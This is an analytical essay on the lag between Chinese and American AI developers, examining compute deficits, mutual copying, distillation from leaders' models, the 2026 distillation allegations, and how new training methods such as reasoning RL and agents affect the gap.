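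Leaders find it hardest to hide the fact that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one company has made a breakthrough, others know that the effort can pay off and are willing to spend heavily on it. The academics who copied AlphaFold 2 had little more than a rough outline and the knowledge that it could be done. A company can hide how its model works, but selling the model means showing what it can do. Selling access also lets followers train on the model's outputs, which can pass on some of its abilities without revealing the method.

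### Copying in both directions

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold compute deficit, mainly because leaders copy too. Chinese companies have published many of their best ideas, including DeepSeek's methods for reducing the memory that attention needs and the compute that reinforcement learning needs. American companies can use these methods.

There is plenty of recent evidence that American developers borrow from China. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. One attraction is the price. Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. But building a product on a model is different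 from using its methods to train a better one, so we can infer little from this about how much the leaders' own models have benefited.

The formula supports Epoch AI's conclusion, because instant copying in both directions removes only the delay and leaves the seven to ten months caused by the compute deficit. To shorten the lag further, the followers would need better methods than the leaders have, which they cannot get by copying.

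Copying arguably saves followers the compute that leaders spend on failed ideas. Suppose a leader has to test ten ideas, each using the same amount of compute, to find the one that works. A follower that learns which idea worked can test only that one, using a tenth of the compute. The follower could then spend more of its compute on training its best model, which would make R smaller for training runs than for whole budgets.

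So far, followers do not seem to have gained much from avoiding dead ends. Limited evidence suggests that their compute deficit is no smaller for single training runs than for whole budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copied methods need a lot of testing too. Avoiding dead ends probably helps a small company compete, but there is no good evidence that it offsets much of a tenfold deficit.

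### When a follower overtakes

Leaders do sometimes lose their place, as Britain did to the United States. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, explain this by the kind of technical change involved. Gradual improvement favours the leader, because a country gets better at an industry by working in it, but a fundamentally new technology can favour the follower. The new technology may at first be less productive than the old one is for experienced firms, so firms in the leading country have no reason to switch. Firms in the following country have less experience to give up and pay lower wages, so the new technology is profitable for them. If it later proves better, the follower overtakes the leader. Their example is the Dutch, who dominated shipping, banking and trade in the eighteenth century and left cotton spinning to the poorer English.

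They list four conditions for this to happen:

- The leader's wages must be much higher than the follower's.
- The new technology must look unproductive at first to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one.
- The new technology must eventually be much better.

AI has met these conditions only in part. Chinese researchers earn less, but compute is the scarcer resource, and the follower has too little of it. Reasoning models were a major breakthrough, but they built on existing language models, so the leaders' experience was still useful. OpenAI, one of the leaders, also developed the first reasoning model.

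Brezis and colleagues also assume that whatever one firm learns benefits its whole country, so no single firm gains by accepting early losses on a new technology. This assumption fits AI poorly because a large AI company can keep much of what it learns to itself for a while, which gives it a reason to invest early in an unproven method.

OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including modern language models, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute. Leaders may still be too cautious. Epoch AI points out that a failed training run costs more when the run is larger, so leading companies might keep to proven methods while companies with few chips try riskier ones that save compute. A Chinese developer's best chance of overtaking the leaders would be a new method that needs little compute and makes their experience much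 less valuable, but no breakthrough so far has done both.

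## How much of the deficit does training on leaders' outputs make up?

Training on a leader's outputs probably removes about half of the lag that a tenfold compute deficit causes. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this lets a follower get by on several times less compute, but not ten times less. A threefold saving would reduce an R of 10 to an effective 3.3 and shorten the lag by about five months.

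### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer the knowledge of large, slow models to small ones that were cheap enough to offer to many users.

Their method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. A model that identifies pictures gives every possible label a probability, and even the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being labeled "garbage truck", but a much smaller chance of being labeled "carrot". Ordinary training examples contain only the right label. A student that learns to match all the teacher's probabilities gets more information from each example, so it needs fewer of them.

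Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained on its own made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the larger one's probabilities, it made only 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The larger network's probabilities for images of other digits had shown which of them looked a little like a 3.

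Language models predict the next token of a text, so a student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. But companies that sell access to a closed model usually provide its written answers and few or none of the probabilities. Followers therefore train on the text alone, as if an expert had written it. This is usually called "distillation", though Epoch AI considers the name inaccurate.

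A follower can also use the teacher as a judge in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model improves by trial and error. The student answers a question, the teacher scores the answer, and the score is the reward. This is useful for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude this way.

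Distillation saves compute because the leader has already done much of the trial and error. A model that learns by RL has to generate a great many attempts, most of which may fail. A student model can train directly on the answers that worked.

### Results from DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented example of training on a stronger model's outputs is in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open-weight models on them, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It estimates that creating this kind of training data took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices.

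The table compares the Qwen2.5 students with R1 and two American models of the time. AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students, and MATH is a set of competition problems. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores 25% on average.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
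| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not published | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest student beat both American models at mathematics but did little better than guessing at science. Epoch AI finds that the saving in pretraining compute was also uneven, with the students needing several times less for their GPQA scores and at least a hundred times less for their MATH scores. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. A saving that varies this much between tests is a poor guide to general ability.

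DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RL and no teacher. Over more than 10,000 training steps, the model made more than five million attempts. It scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on R1's examples. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports averages over several tests of 71.55 for DeepSeek's distilled model and 58.45 for the RL one. Having a teacher helped less in a similar experiment by the French company Mistral AI, where the distilled model scored 60.71 and the RL model 58.91.

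These students needed very little new data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, which is less than 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. But Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen2.5 models. Distillation improved their reasoning but did not replace the pretraining.

### Savings on a wider range of tasks

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built partly from machine-written examples of reasoning. The institute trained its 32-billion-parameter model on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, so the training took roughly a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because the institute also improved its data and methods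 in other ways.

Even sixfold probably overstates the saving at equal ability. The latest version of Olmo 3 beat Qwen 3 32B on only seven of 16 tests, and on GPQA it scored 57.5% to Qwen's 67.3%. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks, but Ettinger and colleagues, who developed it, say only that they narrowed the gap.

Small commercial models also suggest a several-fold saving. OpenAI distilled GPT-5 mini from GPT-5, and the mini model runs so fast that it plausibly has several times fewer parameters. Yet in direct comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. These votes overstate the small model's ability, since OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. The saving is also in parameters, and the saving in training compute may differ.

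Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran a more controlled test with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained on ordinary text. Distillation gave better results only up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary training did as well or better. This threshold was higher for larger students. A stronger teacher also helped only up to a point, beyond which it became too hard to imitate and the student's performance fell.

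They also found that distillation was never worthwhile for a developer that had to train a teacher just to produce one student. It makes sense when the teacher already exists or has other uses. A follower can use the teacher that the leader has already trained. The leader can distil its best model into cheaper ones, but it has no stronger teacher for the best model. Distillation therefore helps the follower more than the leader, whereas most gains in algorithmic efficiency help both.

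The limits that Busbridge and colleagues found may not apply directly to Chinese developers. Their student models were trained to match the teacher's full probabilities throughout pretraining, while a follower usually trains its own pretrained model on the teacher's written answers. Their largest model was also much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

None of this evidence measures how much compute a follower saves in reaching a leader's general ability, which is why Epoch AI's conclusion is so tentative. A two- to fivefold saving seems a reasonable estimate. The lower end allows for small student models doing badly on broad tests.

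### Adding the saving to the formula

Let M be the factor by which distillation reduces the compute that a follower needs. M = 3 means that the follower can reach a given level with a third of the compute. Distillation then multiplies the follower's effective compute by M, so the leader's advantage falls from R × e^(g_a d) to R × e^(g_a d) / M, and the lag becomes:

lag = (ln R + g_a d − ln M) / (g_c + g_a)

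With a tenfold compute deficit, a six-month diffusion delay and efficiency tripling each year, the lag is nearly 13 months without distillation. Distillation with M = 3 cuts it to (2.30 + 0.55 − 1.10) / 2.71 = 0.65 years, or about eight months. The table gives other values, again with compute growing fivefold a year.

| Saving from distillation (M) | Lag, threefold efficiency gain | Lag, tenfold efficiency gain |
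|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 12.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 2 | 9.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 | 7.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 5 | 5.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 3.5 months |

An M between 3 and 4 gives the seven-month lag that Chinese developers have averaged since 2023. The lag of about five months in mid-2026 requires an M of about 6, which is above the likely range.

The fit with the seven-month average is encouraging but proves little, because M calculated this way includes the effects of everything the formula leaves out. For example, training towards public benchmarks would look the same as a larger M. The result also depends on the other assumptions, and M would be only 1 if methods spread instantly and efficiency improved tenfold a year.

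A constant M shortens the lag but does not make it keep shrinking. The lag fell by two or three months in the first half of 2026, and for M to account for that, it would have had to grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2 in that time. This is possible, since Anthropic reported in February that the distillation of its models was intensifying, but nobody has measured M at two dates.

The formula also fails for very large savings. At M = 17 it gives a lag of zero, but the follower must wait until it can use the leader's model, then collect outputs and train on them. Collecting and training can be quick. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and the Olmo 3 team needed only about nine days for all the training after pretraining.

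### Why long and varied tasks save less

A student model learns best the tasks its examples cover. A set of solved mathematics problems can teach it a general way of working through such problems, but a model meant to run a company's accounts, repair software and search the web needs examples of each task. Epoch AI also warns that developers may optimise distilled models for particular benchmarks, which would make M higher on those benchmarks than on other work.

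Long tasks, which may take an AI agent hundreds of steps, are also harder to learn from a teacher's examples. The examples show the steps that the teacher took, so once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation that the examples do not cover. RL is better suited to long tasks because the model practises on the results of its own actions, including its mistakes.

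Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, says that reasoning well in many settings typically takes large-scale RL. Epoch AI agrees and expects followers will still have to build practice environments and run the RL themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical but that going further may still take stronger base models and more RL.

Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, except for the follower's own RL, where it saves nothing. If RL accounts for a fifth of the compute, the follower needs 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original amount, so M is 3.6. If RL accounts for half, the follower needs 0.55 of the original amount, and M is only 1.8. In the example with a six-month delay, the lag rises from seven months to ten.

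M should therefore fall as developers spend a larger share of their compute on RL. The teacher can offset part of this fall by scoring the student's attempts and writing practice tasks. According to Anthropic, the companies that distil its models collect tasks for RL as well as finished answers. But the follower still has to run the student's attempts on its own chips.

### The allegations of 2026

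In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply). It made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that in the letter Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

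*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, puts the total at 44.8 million or more. It cautions that these are Anthropic's own figures and that nobody has independently verified them.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main abilities allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |
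| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning as an agent, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |

Anthropic competes with all four companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to Claude. It is well placed to count exchanges on its own service but cannot see how much they improved a rival's model.

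The volumes are large enough to matter for at least some of the companies. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would contain only about a billion tokens, so Claude probably contributed much less to DeepSeek's models than to MiniMax's. But DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of other models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

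After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Fable and K3 were released 37 days apart. Judging by the nine days that Olmo 3 took, that was probably long enough to train a finished base model on Fable's answers. But K3 is far larger than Olmo 3, and Moonshot could hardly have pretrained it in that time.

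Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such traces would be evidence that American models' outputs had reached the training data, but not that a company had put them there on purpose. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding machine-written text, but that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

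In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. Osmonbekov reports that the agencies also claimed this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. Such a figure does leave out the cost of any teacher model, which another company paid.

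A joint report in November from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China makes the strongest claim, that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report only partly corroborates the earlier claims, because the committees drew on the agencies' September advisory and consulted leading American AI developers. They also received classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

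The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to its own scientific work. The public therefore has only the accusers' account of the numbers, though the companies' silence is not evidence of guilt.

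### Does distillation explain the lag?

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on what they have taken from American models. Just Security likewise concludes that the Chinese developers' efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Fedasiuk thinks that distillation explains less than many people in Washington would like to believe, and that stopping it would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek did RL, and says that Moonshot developed its method for coordinating many agents by itself.

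These positions are closer than they sound. With M = 3, distillation would shorten the lag by five months, a significant part of it. But without distillation, Chinese developers would still be only about 13 months behind, and they would still need engineers good enough to get the most out of their chips. The House committees' claim that "much" of the progress rests on extraction is also compatible with this, unless it means that Chinese developers would have made little progress on their own.

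The history of the lag cannot show how much distillation makes up for the compute deficit. SCSP estimates that the gap on the ECI shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the alleged extraction from 2024, so it would have been under way both as the gap narrowed and as it widened. SCSP stresses that convergence does not establish causation, because benchmark scores cannot separate a developer's own progress from gains due to distillation.

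Differences between companies are weak evidence against a dominant role for distillation. MiniMax allegedly had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot and nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek, yet both have come closer to the leaders than MiniMax has. So has Z.ai, which Anthropic did not name in either disclosure, though it could have benefited indirectly by building on other Chinese models. The evidence is weak because the counts leave out distillation from other companies' models and any activity that Anthropic did not notice.

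A better test would be whether the lag grows when leaders restrict access to their models. If M fell from 3 to 1, the lag should grow from about eight months to nearly 13. The growth would be gradual, because followers would keep the outputs they had already collected and the models they had trained on them. If the lag had hardly changed after a year or two, distillation could not have mattered very much.

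Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the general public comes close to such a test. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. That was about five months after Mythos Preview's launch, no longer than the usual lag in AISI's hacking tests. Withholding the model seems not to have slowed Z.ai down, but Z.ai could have learned instead from Fable 5, which is almost as capable on the ECI and had been on general sale since June.

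The effects of future restrictions will also be hard to interpret, because the new rule on renting chips abroad took effect in November 2026. If the lag grows in 2027, the cause could be a smaller M, a larger R or both. Comparing companies would help if some lost access to American models but kept their chips. A developer could also measure M directly by training the same large base model with and without a leader's outputs, adding RL to both versions, and comparing them on private tests of long tasks. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model is the nearest published equivalent, but DeepSeek tested the models on short problems and did not apply RL to the distilled version.

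## Why are followers closest just after a new training method appears?

Followers are closest just after a new training method appears because the first training runs use little enough compute for them to match. The lag is then little more than the time it takes to copy the method. It grows once the leaders put much of their compute into the method and followers cannot do the same. Only one case, DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's first reasoning model, supports this well. The turn to AI agents in late 2025 only partly fits this pattern.

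### Cheap early gains

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same capability, so the earliest increases cost far less than later ones. Raising spending on a new method from $100,000 to $1 million takes an extra $900,000, while a similar gain from raising it from $100 million to $1 billion takes an extra $900 million. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget can easily find $900,000 but may be unable to find $900 million.

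Reasoning models needed little extra training compute at first. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that OpenAI's o1 did far better on mathematics and science questions than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without much more training compute. The gain came from an extra stage of training, mostly RL.

In a toy model where capability depends only on RL compute, the leader starts with a run of 10^23 FLOP and makes its runs ten times larger every four months. In month 12 it reaches 10^26 FLOP, the most it can afford for any training run. The follower starts four months later and scales up at the same pace, but its smaller budget limits it to 10^25 FLOP, which it also reaches in month 12. From then on, each developer's RL compute grows only as fast as its whole budget, 4.5-fold a year.

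| Month | Leader's RL compute (FLOP) | Follower's RL compute (FLOP) | Lag | Lag if efficiency also triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 4.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 4.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 18 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 24 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 13.4 months | 10.6 months |
| 30 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 18.1 months | 10.6 months |

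In month 18, for example, the follower has 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The leader passed that level a little after month 9, so the lag is about nine months. By month 30, the lag is about 18 months.

The lag grows because growth in the leader's RL compute slows from 1,000-fold a year to 4.5-fold, while the compute deficit stays tenfold in every row. With no efficiency gains, the basic formula gives a lag of ln 10 / ln 1,000 years, or four months, at the faster rate and ln 10 / ln 4.5 years, or 18 months, at the slower one. The follower's limited budget matters because it keeps the deficit at tenfold. A follower without that limit would have reached 10^26 FLOP in month 16 and stayed four months behind.

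The assumed growth rates are realistic for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute, almost certainly for reasoning training. The later rate of 4.5-fold a year lies between the two rates in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which are fourfold for leading models of all kinds since 2018 and fivefold for leading language models.

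Efficiency gains that both developers share would shorten the lag considerably. If efficiency triples each year, the lag levels off at less than 11 months (last column), and if it rises tenfold each year, at about seven months. A tenfold compute deficit produces nearly the same lags in general, because a mature method is just another use of compute.

Another method that needs little compute at first would cut the lag again. Suppose one appears in month 30, the follower takes four months to copy it, and a tenfold increase in compute adds as much capability under the new method as under the old. The follower is then behind by a factor of ten in each method, or two tenfold steps in all. But the leader is now gaining 0.3 steps a month, so it passed the follower's level only 6.6 months ago. Without efficiency gains, the lag falls from 18 months to less than seven by month 37, and it starts growing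 again in month 42, when the new method also uses up the follower's budget. A follower's average lag therefore depends partly on how often such methods appear.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025) notes that R1 was the first model to publicly match o1. DeepSeek did this before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, even though all three had plenty of compute.

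DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of its V3 model and first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using RL alone. The training problems had answers that a program could check, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or the output of a piece of code. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward r for being correct and for following the required format. DeepSeek then compared every answer with the others in its group:

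A = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model. Comparing answers within a group also saves compute, because the usual alternative needs a second model of similar size to predict the rewards.

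DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as the model learned to check its own work. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a larger set of selected answers and two more rounds of reinforcement learning.

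*DeepSeek-R1* compares the result with the December 2024 version of o1. The o1 scores are the ones OpenAI reported, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
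| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in contest mathematics and nearly matched it in contest programming, the areas where the new method worked best. It was far behind on factual questions. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, which took a lot of compute even before the new method appeared, so a shortage of compute should show up in answers to those questions.

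### How much compute R1 took

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10^25, which gives an R of 10. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that later training added little. Both totals are therefore almost entirely pretraining compute, and their ratio is a poor measure of the gap in reasoning training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL compute o1 used. Its high price suggests that it is a larger model than R1, in which case each practice answer would have taken more compute.

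DeepSeek has published its RL costs. It trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about eight days, then R1 on the same chips in less than four. Including the creation of training data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. At the speed and 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for a similar Nvidia chip, that is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and $1 million, and about 5% of the compute used to pretrain V3.

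The RL run also used very little of DeepSeek's hardware. Press reports put the company's stock at 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. If that is right, the 512 chips used for the run were about 1% of the stock, and a company with a tenth as many chips as DeepSeek could have done the same training.

The $294,000 covers only the last step. It leaves out the older A100 chips that DeepSeek used to try the method on a smaller model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also spent about $6 million on the base model, V3. Neither sum includes the research behind V3. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* says that one of V3's main inventions, a way to save memory, took a team several months, and estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Adding reasoning to a finished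 model therefore cost far less than producing a base model good enough for the method to work.

The four months between o1-preview and R1 are also a poor measure of how long the copying took. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023 and had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic was faster than DeepSeek but released its model later.

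### The prediction that the lag would grow

A few days after R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that followers would soon fall back. He called early 2025 a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they had a strong base model, because every company was still spending so little on RL that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this period to end "rapidly" because companies were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

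Amodei's comparison of two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, supports the argument, because the lag was shorter for R1, whose training method was new. He judged V3, an ordinary pretrained model, close to American models that were seven to ten months older. R1 matched o1 on reasoning tasks four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek released the two models less than four weeks apart, so its chips can hardly have changed much in between.

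Amodei was an interested party, and the essay also complicates the argument. Amodei guessed that the main American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. With compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, a deficit that small would produce a lag of only three to five months even without a new method that needs little compute. But it would not explain why V3 was further behind than R1.

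The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) gives another reason to expect the lag to grow. Reasoning training did not work until base models were about as good as GPT-4, so the think tank expected larger base models to multiply the benefits of this training. It also pointed out that the export controls had not had time to take full effect.

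According to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, the period when RL takes relatively little compute would end by 2026 if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from roughly R1's level. RL compute would then match that of the largest training runs, and its growth would slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. Starting from DeepSeek's own lower figure would delay this by only about two months.

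Epoch AI was unsure that the growth could last even that long. Developers might run out of hard problems with checkable answers, or find that training models on mathematics and coding helps little with other work. They might also need a lot of compute for experiments to learn which problems and rewards are useful. Any of these would slow the leaders before they reached the limits of their budgets. A follower with less compute might then catch up, unless the obstacle was the compute needed for experiments.

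Ord is more pessimistic about RL in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. OpenAI's published results suggest that using 10,000 times as much compute for RL improves a model only as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute to answer. Ord concludes that developers could manage such increases in RL compute only because they started from "a very low base", and that most future gains will have to come from longer reasoning. That would move the followers' problem from training to serving users. Chinese companies' compute deficit is somewhat smaller for serving users, but they would need the extra compute every time someone used the model.

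### What happened to RL compute and the lag

RL compute grew quickly at first, increasing tenfold from o1 to o3. Public data is too limited to tell whether it reached the size of the largest training runs by 2026, as Epoch AI expected. Amodei's prediction is easier to check against the lag.

On the ECI, the prediction looks right for 2025, when the lag grew to more than seven months by December. The toy model with threefold efficiency gains roughly matches this, with a lag of between five and six months in December, 15 months after o1-preview. But the evidence that the lag grew in 2025 is only moderately strong. For open-weight models, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a lag in early 2026 only slightly longer than in October 2025.

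The prediction was less accurate in 2026, when the lag should have kept growing towards about ten months but had shrunk to between four and five by July. Either followers had found other ways to save compute, or another method that needed little compute had appeared.

Amodei was also wrong if he meant that fewer companies would be able to make good reasoning models. DeepSeek had published R1's weights and training method, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes as its most important effect on US policy. In November 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that many Chinese companies had come close to the best open models in only six months. Some of them had started building such models only after DeepSeek's success. However, these companies were catching up with DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Amodei may have meant only that fewer would keep up with the leaders.

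### The turn to agents

The shift to agents, models that work through long tasks such as repairing a large program, may be the next case. scaling01 sees at most two breaks in the trend of AI progress over about five years. One is the arrival of reasoning models in the third quarter of 2024. The other, which scaling01 calls more arguable, is the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when agents started to become much more useful.

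If training agents was another new method that needed little compute, followers' lag should have shrunk soon after it appeared, especially in agent work. The lag did shrink, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders in coding and agent work than in general ability.

Z.ai also progressed quickly in hacking. Willison (2026) quotes a test in which Anthropic asked models to take full control of a program by exploiting its flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, never succeeded, and neither did Anthropic's Opus 4.6. By September, about three months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials, two-thirds of the 6% rate of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Success rates this low are a rough guide, but the rise from zero is what one would expect soon after a new method appears.

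The timing fits less well. The fastest-improving Chinese developers began gaining on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out in November. They may have learned from earlier American agents, but if so, the new method started before November.

The leaders did not slow down either. By scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic, whose model had started the shift to agents, has been gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview. OpenAI has gained about 14 a year, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot about 16 and 14. The Chinese developers thus kept up with OpenAI but not with Anthropic.

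Training agents probably also takes a lot of compute from an early stage. DeepSeek did little RL on software tasks for R1 because each attempt took so long to test, and R1 improved on V3 much less in software repair than in mathematics. When attempts take hours, a smaller compute budget should start to hold developers back sooner. Results from AISI's simulated cyberattacks, in which a model may use 100 million tokens on one task, weakly support this. GLM-5.2 did only about as well in them as Opus 4.5, which was seven months old, although Z.ai's own coding results put it close to the newer Opus 4.8.

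Kimi K3 was also larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, so some of its gain may have come simply from more compute.

### Rival explanations

Distillation is the most serious rival explanation, especially for 2026, because Anthropic's allegations of that year mostly concern coding and agent work. It is a weaker explanation for R1. OpenAI showed only o1's final answers, so DeepSeek could not easily have copied its reasoning. DeepSeek also told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of those reviewers, could not be completely sure of this, but he thought other groups' attempts to repeat the work had shown that RL was probably enough.

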